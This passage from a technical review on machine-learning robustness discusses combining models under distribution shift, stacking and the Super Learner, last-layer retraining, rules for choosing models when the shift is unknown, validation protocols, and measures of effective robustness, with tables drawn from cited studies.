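The 89% reduction in the first row, relative to the best candidate, does not measure robustness to distribution shift, because the source and target inputs have the same distribution and the same formula produces the labels. Only the inputs visible to each model differ. Dong and colleagues call this "shortcut shift", but it is not a shift by the definition used so far.

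The large gains instead reflect how well the candidates complement each other. They share no inputs, so each has access to half of what determines the label, and the best one explains 48% of the variation. The formula is also unusually easy to divide between them, because every term except the product $x_{15}x_{16}$ depends only on inputs 1 to 15 or only on inputs 16 to 30. Adding the two models' estimates, which a linear combination can do, therefore gives nearly the right answer.

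In the last row, every candidate receives every input. The best single model has an error of 0.0608, and Frontier Learning lowers it by 9%. The zero-shot model in that row has an error of 0.0687, which is lower than the error of the combination in the first row, where each model receives only some of the inputs. A developer who could give the source model all the inputs would therefore gain more from that than from combining the models. That may be impossible when hospitals record different measurements, and the simulation is then a fair model of how much a combination can help.

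### Paintings and intensive care

The two experiments on real data do involve shifts. In the first, networks classified DomainNet pictures into 345 categories, with paintings as the target. The directly trained network was also pretrained, since it started from ImageNet weights. The sketch model was a black box, and the other three candidates contributed 256 features each.

| Model | Accuracy on paintings |
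|---|---|
| Zero-shot, from sketches | 31.76% |
| Fine-tuned, from clip art | 67.21% |
| Fine-tuned, from photographs | 67.85% |
| Directly trained on paintings | 68.17% |
| Frontier Learning | 69.55% |

The gain of 1.38 points over the best candidate is large compared with the standard deviations across the ten runs, which were at most 0.16 points. The cause of the gain is less clear. Dong and colleagues suggest that the linear model can give a weak candidate little weight, but they report no run without the sketch model. They also do not compare their method with stacking, the standard way to learn a combination of predictions.

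Joining any three networks might also have helped, even without different source data. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2022) joined the representations of networks that were deliberately alike but trained separately. The joined features improved accuracy far more when the task or distribution changed than on the original distribution. A single network of the same total size, trained from scratch, did worse. A useful control for the painting experiment would therefore be to join three directly trained networks with different random seeds. If their joined features also reached about 69.5%, the photographs and clip art would have contributed little.

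The second experiment predicts death in hospital from discharge summaries. Each type of intensive-care unit is an environment, and the cardiovascular unit is the target. Its 11,356 samples include only about 430 deaths, so Dong and colleagues mainly use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who died, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flagged. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.038, the death rate.

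| Model | AUPRC | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, surgical unit | 0.5576 | 0.9470 |
| Zero-shot, coronary unit | 0.5680 | 0.9492 |
| Directly trained on the target unit | 0.5664 | 0.9523 |
| Fine-tuned, from the medical unit | 0.6494 | 0.9619 |
| Frontier Learning | 0.6638 | 0.9452 |

The advantage in AUPRC is 0.0144, less than half the standard deviation of either result (0.031 and 0.033), so it is weak evidence that combining the models helped. Frontier Learning also has the lowest AUC of the five. Its accuracy of 92.99% is the highest, but lower than the roughly 96% achieved by predicting that every patient survives. The task is also easier than forecasting death early in a stay, because a discharge summary describes the whole stay, including its outcome.

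The linear model has 1,024 features here, more than twice the number of deaths in the whole dataset. That makes overfitting easy, which may be one reason the result is less convincing than for paintings.

Dong and colleagues do not report how the combined model performs on source data, so neither experiment traces a frontier between source and target accuracy. They use "frontier" in a "more model-centric sense" to mean the library itself. A developer could trace a source-target frontier with the same features by fitting the linear model to a weighted sum of source and target losses and varying the weight. If the losses are convex, this would cover the whole frontier for those features, apart from ties. A developer who will use the model only on the target does not need the frontier, just a single model chosen for low target risk.

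### Stacking and the Super Learner

Stacking, which David Wolpert proposed in 1992, avoids rewarding models for memorised labels by fitting the combination to predictions on examples that the models have not seen. In *Super Learner*, van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007) give a general version with these steps:

1. Divide the labelled data into $V$ equal parts, or folds.
2. For each fold, train every candidate on the other folds and record its predictions on the one left out.
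3. Fit a regression of the labels on these held-out predictions.
4. Retrain every candidate on all the data, and combine their predictions with the fitted regression.

In the earlier example with a memorising network, held-out predictions would show the network's real error of 0.5. If the two models' errors average zero and are independent, and the weights sum to 1, the best combination weights the network by 2/7 and the zero-shot model by 5/7. Its target risk is about 0.14, lower than either model's.

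The guarantee is also stronger, because it concerns new data. Let $d(\alpha)$ be the average squared distance between the combination with weights $\alpha$ and the best possible predictor $f_0$, when the candidates train on all folds but one. If $\hat\alpha$ are the weights with the lowest held-out error, then for any $\delta > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}[d(\hat\alpha)] \le (1+\delta)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\alpha d(\alpha)\Big] + C(\delta)\,\frac{V \log n}{n}.$$

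An imaginary "oracle" that knows the true distribution and picks the best weights achieves the minimum on the right. The Super Learner thus does almost as well as the oracle, apart from a term that shrinks as the sample grows. With ten folds, $V\log n / n$ is about 0.03 for 3,000 examples but 0.19 for 300, before multiplying by the constant $C(\delta)$. The theorem therefore gives little assurance to a hospital with a few hundred labelled X-rays.

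The theorem assumes independent examples from one distribution, bounded labels and predictions, and a finite list of possible weights. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) emphasises that the inequality applies to a choice among finitely many weight vectors, though a fine grid can come close to the continuous optimum. It also says when the extra term becomes negligible, which is when the oracle's excess risk shrinks more slowly than $\log n / n$. (van der Laan and colleagues print this condition upside down.)

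The table compares the Super Learner with the best single method in several of the tests. Each error is relative to that of ordinary least squares, which is set to 1.

| Test | Best single method | Super Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with binary inputs | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Simulation with quadratic terms | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Four simulations together | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.98 | 0.98 |
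| HIV drug resistance | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The best single method changed from test to test, which is the main argument for combining methods instead of choosing one beforehand. But the fitted weights are a poor guide to how good each method is. In the simulation with quadratic terms, three linear methods had nearly the same error but received weights of −0.73, −0.92 and 0.61, because their predictions were almost interchangeable.

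*Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (2023) proves, without an extra term, that a particular kind of stacking gives strictly lower expected risk than the single model selected using the same data. The result requires the numbers of dimensions in the candidate regressions to differ by at least three. The selected model may not be the best candidate.

All these results apply to new data from the same distribution as the held-out examples. *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner* (2022) notes this of cross-validation generally. The guarantee therefore covers target risk only if the folds contain target data; with source data, it covers source risk. The candidates can still include models trained elsewhere. A zero-shot model needs no retraining, while a fine-tuned model is trained again from its source weights for each fold. Stacking the predictions of the models in Dong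 and colleagues' library could therefore provide a guarantee about new target data.

Stacking representations is harder than stacking predictions. The same-numbered hidden feature may represent different things in networks trained on different folds, so their held-out features do not form consistent columns for a regression. One solution is to divide the target data once, train the candidates on one part and fit the linear model on the other, though this leaves fewer labels for each stage. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses such a single-split Super Learner for predictions, to avoid training every network several times.

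### Retraining only the last layer

If the library contains only one white-box network, combining representations reduces to retraining that network's last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argues that this often works because ordinary training learns the useful features but gives spurious ones too much weight.

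As evidence, they trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird, so the network never saw a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, even though its predictions often followed the background instead.

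Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the network's features and fits a new last layer to a small sample with the same number of examples from each group. The sample comes from validation data because reusing training data gave worse results. DFR fits ten last layers, each on a different balanced subset, and averages their weights. The table lists worst-group accuracy, then mean accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training data.

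| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

These results show a trade-off between distributions, unlike the Frontier Learning results. Compared with ERM, DFR gains 8.8 to 41.4 points on the worst group and loses 0.7 to 4.9 points of mean accuracy. It dominates group DRO on Waterbirds, group DRO dominates it on CelebA, and neither dominates on the other two datasets. DFR takes much less compute than group DRO and needs group labels only for the validation data, but it fits the last layer to examples that group DRO uses only for tuning.

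Later work attributed the gain mainly to the balance of the new sample. Earlier experiments had suggested that retraining the last layer helps even when the new sample is as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both training and retraining. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the new sample was better balanced than the training data. On CivilComments, the result was close to that of a whole network trained with the same ratio.

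The same reasoning suggests using a labelled target sample when one is available. Kirichenko and colleagues cite concurrent work by Rosenfeld and colleagues, who got strong results by retraining the last layer on target data. Retraining can return the original last layer, so an unpenalised fit has the same training-sample guarantee as Frontier Learning. If the network was not previously trained on these examples, standard theory for linear models also limits how far the risk on new data can exceed that of the best last layer. Even the best last layer may perform poorly if the features omit information needed for the target distribution.

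Kirichenko and colleagues found such an omission in an experiment that joined a simple digit to a harder photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in every training example, retraining the last layer did not let the network classify the photograph accurately. When the digit matched in 99% of examples, retraining brought accuracy close to that of a network trained without the digit.

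Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), training only a new last layer gave a validation AUC of 59.5%, the lowest of the adaptation strategies tested and not far above the 50% expected by chance. A hospital whose images differ greatly from a network's pretraining data may therefore have to fine-tune deeper layers, or add a candidate with better features, before a linear combination can help.

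## Choosing one model when the shift is unknown

A hospital that needs a diagnostic model before it has any labelled X-rays of its own cannot fit a combination of models to target data. A developer who serves such hospitals may have traced a Pareto frontier, but that only rules out the dominated models. Someone still has to choose among the rest, and sensible rules for choosing can select different models.

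### Three rules for choosing

In the shape-and-colour example, suppose shape is still right 75% of the time in the new environment, but the developer knows only that colour is right at some rate $r$ between 0.7 and 1. Following shape scores 75% and following colour scores $r$. Predicting against shape scores 25% and predicting against colour scores at most 30%, so following shape dominates both. Following shape is more accurate than following colour when $r$ is below 0.75 and less accurate when $r$ is above it, so these two models stay on the frontier.

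Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of distributions that the developer considers possible. Three common rules are:

- The worst-case rule picks the model with the lowest value of $\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} R_P(f)$.
- The average rule needs a probability distribution $\pi$ over $\mathcal{U}$ and picks the model with the lowest $\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\pi}[R_P(f)]$.
- Minimax regret picks the model with the lowest value of $\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\big[R_P(f) - \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}} R_P(g)\big]$. The difference in brackets is the regret, the extra risk compared with the best available model for that distribution.

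| Model | Lowest accuracy | Average accuracy, uniform $r$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 25 points, at $r=1$ |
| Colour | 70% | 85% | 5 points, at $r=0.7$ |

The worst-case rule selects the shape model, while the average rule and minimax regret select the colour model. Further measurement of the two models could not resolve this disagreement, because their accuracy at every value of $r$ is already known.

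The worst-case rule requires no probabilities, but its choice depends entirely on the least favourable distribution in $\mathcal{U}$. Here the developer gives up as many as 25 points at $r=1$ to gain 5 at $r=0.7$. As with group DRO, an environment with very noisy labels can determine the choice. Regret avoids this problem by subtracting the lowest risk that any available model achieves in each environment.

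Regret has its own drawback, because it depends on which other models are available. Suppose we add a model, based on another feature, whose accuracy falls linearly from 100% at $r=0.7$ to 60% at $r=1$. The colour model's largest regret rises to 30 points, the shape model's stays at 25 and the new model's is 40. The minimax-regret choice therefore changes from colour to shape, even though the new model isn't chosen.

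The average rule is only as good as the probabilities. A uniform distribution is a definite claim about the world, and a developer who instead gives a 90% probability to $r=0.7$ and 10% to $r=1$ expects 73% from colour and should pick shape. (Conditional value-at-risk, described earlier, covers the ground between an average and the worst case.)

It would also be a mistake to count the average rule and minimax regret as two votes for colour. Colour's advantage over shape grows in a straight line with $r$, so with these two models both rules just check whether the midpoint of the range is above 0.75. Changing the range matters more here than changing the rule:

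| Range of $r$ | Worst case | Uniform average | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | colour | colour | colour |
| 0.7 to 1 | shape | colour | colour |
| 0.4 to 1 | shape | shape | shape |
| 0 to 1 | shape | shape | shape |

The ID data show that $r$ is 0.9 in one place. They don't show how low it can go elsewhere.

### Letting validation data choose

Developers rarely write down a set of possible distributions. They train networks with many settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data, so the source of the held-out data does the work of a decision rule. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, the DomainBed paper, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz argue that a training method without a way to choose its settings is incomplete. They compare three protocols:

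- *Training-environment validation.* The developer sets aside part of each training environment, pools these parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the new environment resembles the training data.
- *Leaving one environment out.* For each candidate setting, the developer trains once per training environment, each time without that environment, and tests on the one left out. The setting with the best average is then used to train on all of them. This assumes that environments are random draws from one distribution over environments.
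- *Test-environment validation.* The developer picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark. They limit it to 20 queries per method, one for each setting, and to the final network of each run.

On the coloured digits, colour predicts the label correctly 90% and 80% of the time in two environments and 10% in the third. If the third environment is the hidden one, the two main models would score as follows under the protocols.

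| Model | Training environments | Leaving one out | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A method that ignores colour loses 10 points of validation accuracy, so training-environment validation favours any run that uses colour. Holding out one training environment for validation doesn't help, because neither one reverses the correlation between colour and label.

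Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine methods on seven datasets with 20 random settings each. They hid each environment in turn and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden environments.

| Protocol | Coloured digits, ERM | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven datasets, ERM | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
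| Leaving one out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM's advantage of 11.7 points on the coloured digits appears only under test-environment validation. Some of the IRM networks did rely on shape, but the other protocols did not select them. ERM's 52.0% is close to the average of 53.3% expected from the example. Pooled validation favours shape in the two cases where the reversed environment is among the training data, giving 75% in each, and favours colour in the third, where that environment is hidden, giving 10%.

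There is still a good case for training-environment validation. It beat leave-one-environment-out validation across several datasets and methods, though most of the difference in ERM's average comes from the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 69.5% with training-environment validation and 68.7% with leave-one-environment-out. The gap on the digits is probably large because hiding one of the three environments and leaving out another leaves only one to train on. And where ID and OOD accuracy rise together, as on many image benchmarks, the model with the best validation accuracy is a sensible choice.

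The other argument is about fairness between methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses this protocol to keep information from the test environment out of the comparison, but acknowledges that it isn't the only right way to select a model. By the same standard, choosing by worst-group accuracy is oracle selection for any method presented as not needing group labels. PAIR-s, the selection rule described earlier, avoids using test-environment labels or group labels by scoring models on invariance as well as accuracy.

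Critics point to runs in which the protocol fails. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) shows checkpoints with high validation accuracy that do poorly in the test environment, and attributes this to spurious correlations in the validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim to have found the right protocol, since the oracle did about two points better on average.

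I think much of this disagreement goes away once benchmarks and deployment are kept apart.

 

A researcher who tunes on the test environment invalidates the comparison, but a hospital can legitimately tune on its own labelled X-rays because they are the evidence it has.

Training-environment validation is still standard. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, used it to select among 7,402 networks that combine inputs such as video and sound. Specialised methods were usually only slightly better than ERM. On motor faults, the best specialised method averaged 78.2% and ERM 69.9%, while networks trained on the target reached 99.9%. Those networks learned from target labels, whereas DomainBed's oracle uses target labels only to choose among networks trained on other environments, so the gap to 99.9% doesn't measure how much accuracy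 is lost by selecting on training environments.

### What a developer has to assume

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied learning from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. They considered three assumptions: the two input distributions are similar, some classifier in the class has low error on both distributions, and the shift is a pure covariate shift. If either of the first two fails, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed, even if the other two assumptions hold. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that the error in either case can exceed one half with high probability, and that the first two assumptions together are sufficient for success.

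Similarity here depends on the class of classifiers. The survey's measure, the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-distance, compares how often two classifiers from the class disagree on source inputs and on target inputs, using the pair for which these rates differ most. Distributions with no inputs in common can therefore have a distance of zero if the class is simple enough.

An example shows why both assumptions matter. Suppose that source and target inputs never overlap and that every source label is 1. In task A every target label is also 1, and in task B every target label is 0. Both tasks satisfy covariate shift, since no input has two different labels. They also look the same to the developer, who therefore returns the same model for both. Its target error rates on A and B add to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

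If the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1", the two classifiers disagree on every input from either distribution, so the distance is zero. Task B violates the second assumption, because neither classifier does well on both source and target. Adding a classifier that predicts 1 on source inputs and 0 on target inputs gives the class a perfect classifier for each task. But "always 1" and the new classifier disagree on all target inputs and no source inputs, so the distance is as large as possible.

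Ben-David and colleagues also show that importance weighting can greatly help on one task and do serious damage on another, even when the two tasks' training data are indistinguishable. Unlabelled data still help when the assumptions hold. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings where the total sample must grow with the number of possible inputs, but most of it can be unlabelled target data, which are often much cheaper.

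### Guarantees for unseen environments

A developer with many training environments can make an assumption about how environments are generated instead of assumptions about one target. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that training and future environments are drawn independently from the same distribution over environments, and that some model in the class has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha$ in all of them. They seek a model whose error is at most $\tau$ in nearly every new environment.

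Their method picks the model with the lowest maximum error over the $n$ training environments. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new environments in which its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{s\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The exact theorem requires a slightly larger margin to allow for estimated errors. The number $s$, called the domain shattering dimension, is the size of the largest set of environments such that, however the set is divided in two, some model has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment in one part and above $\tau$ in every environment in the other. If all the environments are similar enough, $s$ is 1. It is at most on the order of $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

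The coloured digits illustrate the assumption's benefit. Suppose colour reverses in 10% of all environments. Two random training environments have an 81% chance of containing no reversal, in which case the method picks colour. With 30 environments, that chance falls to 4%. A single reversed environment raises colour's highest training error to 90%, against 25% for shape, so the method picks shape instead.

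Dwork, Hu and Shao prove a nearly matching lower bound, of order $s/n$, for a slightly larger family of environments and a stricter error limit. Three training environments, as in PACS, are therefore too few for a strong guarantee in general. The result also doesn't apply to a hospital that differs systematically from those that share data, since that hospital isn't a draw from the same distribution.

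*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops that assumption. An adversary may choose both the $k$ source environments and the target, as long as some model in the class has error at most $\alpha$ on every source. The motivating example is a diagnostic tool built on data from large research hospitals for use in remote rural ones.

No method can guarantee a low target error under such weak conditions, so the guarantee is relative. Consider all models in the class with an error of at most $\beta$ on every source, where $\beta \ge \alpha$. On every target, the chosen model's error must not exceed the highest error among these models by more than a small allowance $\varepsilon$. This guarantee is useful if all of these models do well on the target.

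The promise is nearly empty on the coloured digits. With $\beta=0.25$, neither training environment rules out shape or colour, so a method that returns colour meets the goal even though colour has 90% error in the reversed environment. The framework accurately describes the position of a developer who has only source data, but it doesn't improve that position.

The sample sizes are more encouraging. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case number of labelled source examples is

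$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,k\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

If survivors may exceed $\beta$ on a small share $\gamma$ of the sources, $1/\gamma$ replaces $k$. With 200 hospitals and $\gamma = 0.05$, this requires roughly a tenth as many examples. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the larger set of survivors may include a worse model.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu also find that labelled target data doesn't reduce the worst-case source requirement until there are on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ target examples, which is about what a developer needs to learn from the target alone. This result concerns learning from a whole class in the worst case. A few target labels may still help a developer choose between two finished models, which is a much easier problem.

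### Predicting accuracy without labels

A new hospital usually has unlabelled X-rays before it has confirmed diagnoses. Several methods use such inputs to predict each candidate model's accuracy. One compares a model's average confidence on the new inputs with its average confidence on validation data. Another, called Agreement, is based on how often different models make the same prediction.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these predictors on 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD test sets in *ODP-Bench*. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance, which is 1 if a predictor puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. They count a predictor as effective if this correlation is above 0.7. In the table, ATC estimates accuracy as the share of inputs on which a model's confidence exceeds a learned threshold. COTT compares a model's predicted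 labels with the label frequencies in validation data.

| Test set | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective predictors, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
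| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays), worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The predictors do well on artificial corruptions, where earlier papers mostly tested them, and poorly on the datasets in the last three rows, where the training data contain strong spurious correlations. Comparing average confidence is the only effective predictor on Waterbirds, where it scores 0.83, but it scores −0.75 on CheXpert, so a developer couldn't know in advance which predictor to trust.

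Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence causes the failure. For example, networks trained on CelebA confidently classify blond men as not blond. The failure did not recur when the researchers tested five of the predictors on single categories of PACS, which are also subgroups but have no strong spurious correlation.

That check leaves out COTT, which may fail partly for a simpler reason, the extreme change in class frequencies. In the worst-group tests, every image has the same true label. A network that labels them all correctly therefore produces label frequencies very unlike those in the validation data, and COTT gives it a bad score.

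Even an ideal predictor would face a problem that no amount of unlabelled data can solve. In the original shape-and-colour example, the two features point to the same label on 70% of ID images and 30% of OOD images. A developer who sees the rate fall to 30% knows that something has changed. But two explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Accuracy of shape | Accuracy of colour |
|---|---|---|
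| Colour has reversed | 75% | 10% |
| Shape has become misleading | 25% | 90% |

Both explanations give exactly the same distribution of images, but the right choice of model is opposite in the two cases. If the colour model is always 90% confident, a predictor that relies on average confidence would favour it in both. This ambiguity can't arise under covariate shift. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues also found that nine predictors were effective on NICO++, a set of photographs with changing backgrounds, which they attribute to the shift being mostly in the inputs.

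### Choosing with a few target labels

A few labelled images can distinguish the two explanations. If colour has reversed, shape is right and colour wrong on 67.5% of images, and the opposite happens on only 2.5%, so ten labels are usually enough. Detecting a small difference takes far more data. At $r=0.7$, shape leads by 5 points, and the developer needs about 640 labelled images before that lead equals two standard errors. A wrong choice also loses much less accuracy in that case.

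The labels have to cover the cases on which the models differ. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts when data are scarce and the shortcut is as strong in the validation data as in the training data. With so few minority examples, model selection and tuning became unreliable. Delzer and Bender argue that earlier studies often made the methods look more robust than they would be in practice by validating on data with plenty of minority examples.

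Suppose the validation data contain ten minority images, and 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80% on that group. Each setting has an 11% chance of getting all ten right. If their errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one scores 100%, and the developer will pick it even though it is no better than the others.

Statistical testing can guard against choosing a setting that scored best by chance. Farzaneh and Simeone present a framework called learn-then-test, in which the developer sets a risk limit $c$ instead of looking for the lowest observed risk. The developer uses labelled calibration data to test, for each of $K$ candidate settings, the hypothesis that its true risk is above $c$, and keeps the setting only if the test rejects that hypothesis. A correction for the number of tests keeps the chance of accepting any setting with a true risk above $c$ below a chosen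 $\delta$.

In a simple version for error rates, a setting passes if its observed error on $n$ examples satisfies

$$\hat R \le c - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 20 settings, a limit of 25% and $\delta = 0.05$, the requirements are:

| Labelled calibration examples | Highest observed error that passes |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 300 | 15.0% |
| 3,000 | 21.8% |

With 50 examples, only a setting that makes no errors can pass. Sharper tests need somewhat fewer examples, and Farzaneh and Simeone also cover methods that collect labels in stages or supplement them with automatically generated ones. A frontier can also help. If the developer uses separate data to keep only five undominated settings, the highest error that can pass with 300 examples rises from 15.0% to 16.2%.

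If several settings pass, the developer still has to choose among them. The guarantee also covers only the distribution that supplied the calibration data. On 300 ID images, the colour rule would have an observed error of about 10% and would pass easily, although it is wrong 90% of the time once colour reverses.

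## What a frontier shows about a claim of robustness

A developer choosing between models often has to judge a claim that one of them is "more robust" than another. The claim can mean at least four things:

- The model has higher OOD accuracy.
- It loses less accuracy between ID and OOD data.
- It has positive effective robustness, so its OOD accuracy is above what its ID accuracy would predict.
- It dominates earlier models.

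A frontier directly tests only whether one model dominates another, not whether it is more robust. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in which one model falls from 80% ID to 75% OOD and another falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first model more robust because it loses 5 points instead of 14, although the second dominates it by being more accurate on both.

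### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to separate robustness from general accuracy. They fit a baseline $\beta$ that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, using ImageNet networks with no special robustness training and no extra training data. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

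The baseline is a straight line on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $x$ with the logarithm of its odds:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = w\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + b.$$

Suppose $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 3$, so the odds of a correct prediction are a third as high OOD as ID. An earlier model with 90% ID accuracy has ID odds of 9 to 1, so the baseline predicts OOD odds of 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy. The model scores exactly that. The table compares it with four other invented models.

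| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop | Baseline | Effective robustness | Dominates the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 90% | 75% | 15 | 75% | 0 | – |
| A | 96% | 80% | 16 | 88.9% | −8.9 | yes |
| B | 85% | 78% | 7 | 65.4% | +12.6 | no |
| C | 75% | 55% | 20 | 50% | +5 | no |
| Guessing among ten classes | 10% | 10% | 0 | 3.6% | +6.4 | no |

Compared with the earlier model, A and B have higher OOD accuracy, and B and the guesser have smaller drops. B, C and the guesser have positive effective robustness. Only A dominates the earlier model. It also dominates the other three, so it is the only model on the frontier, even though it is the only one with negative effective robustness. A developer who cares only about these two distributions should choose A. A researcher might learn more from B, because its training method may also help a larger network.

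Taori and colleagues recognise that effective robustness alone does not make a technique useful, so they also measure relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when a developer applies the technique to a given model. They ask for both to be positive. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks often fail to meet both conditions. On short video clips, scored on the worst of several nearly identical frames, these networks averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness, so they were above the trend but less accurate than ordinary networks on the same frames. Even a model that meets both conditions may not dominate the one it came from. B, for example, gains 3 points OOD over the earlier model but loses 5 points ID.

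Ratios have a similar problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) counts a classifier as robust if it is accurate on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy OOD. By the paper's raw scores on five natural shifts, a large CLIP network keeps 95% and Noisy Student keeps 81%, even though their average OOD accuracies are almost the same, at 72.4% and 71.3%. The ratios differ almost entirely because CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is 76.2% and Noisy Student's is 88.3%.

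Two measures of robustness can rank the same models in opposite orders. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares image networks at different stages of training. The ratio of OOD to ID accuracy correlated at 0.978 with training progress, while effective robustness correlated at between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on the baseline. OOD accuracy rose during training, but more slowly than the baseline predicted from the rise in ID accuracy. The paper treats the negative correlation as a check rather than a firm measurement, because its 24 baseline models span only 82.5% to 89.3% ID accuracy, too narrow a range to determine the baseline well.

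### Which baseline, and which data count as ID

The choice of ID test set can change which model appears more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC networks appeared more robust on ImageNet-V2 when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet networks appeared more robust when the ID test set was drawn from YFCC.

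Suppose two networks both have 60% OOD accuracy. One scores 80% on ImageNet and 70% on YFCC, and the other scores 70% on ImageNet and 80% on YFCC. On either test set, the baseline predicts lower OOD accuracy for the network with the lower score, so that network appears more robust. Training on data that differs from the ID test set is enough to create this advantage.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two ID test sets at once, one for each training dataset. The table gives the average effective robustness of CLIP networks on four OOD test sets. LAION is another collection of captioned images.

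| Training data | ImageNet as the only ID test set | Two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | +2.59 points | +0.77 points |
| LAION | +5.96 points | −0.00 points |

Adding the second test set also made the baseline much better at predicting OOD accuracy. In the LAION comparison, the share of variation explained on ImageNet-R rose from 0.216 to 0.982 across 107 models, too large a rise to attribute to one extra coefficient. The LAION networks' accuracy on the two ID test sets is therefore enough to predict their OOD accuracy. The new calculation doesn't change that OOD accuracy, so a developer who is free to use any of these networks still benefits from the higher accuracy.

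The method needs a known training distribution for every model, which rules out models with private training data. It is also unclear how to apply the method to weight interpolation, because nobody has defined the training distribution of an averaged network. When Shi and colleagues interpolated between LAION networks and their fine-tuned versions, average effective robustness fell from 8.29 to 4.68 points with the second test set, but stayed above 10 points on sketches. They draw no firm conclusion because of this missing definition.

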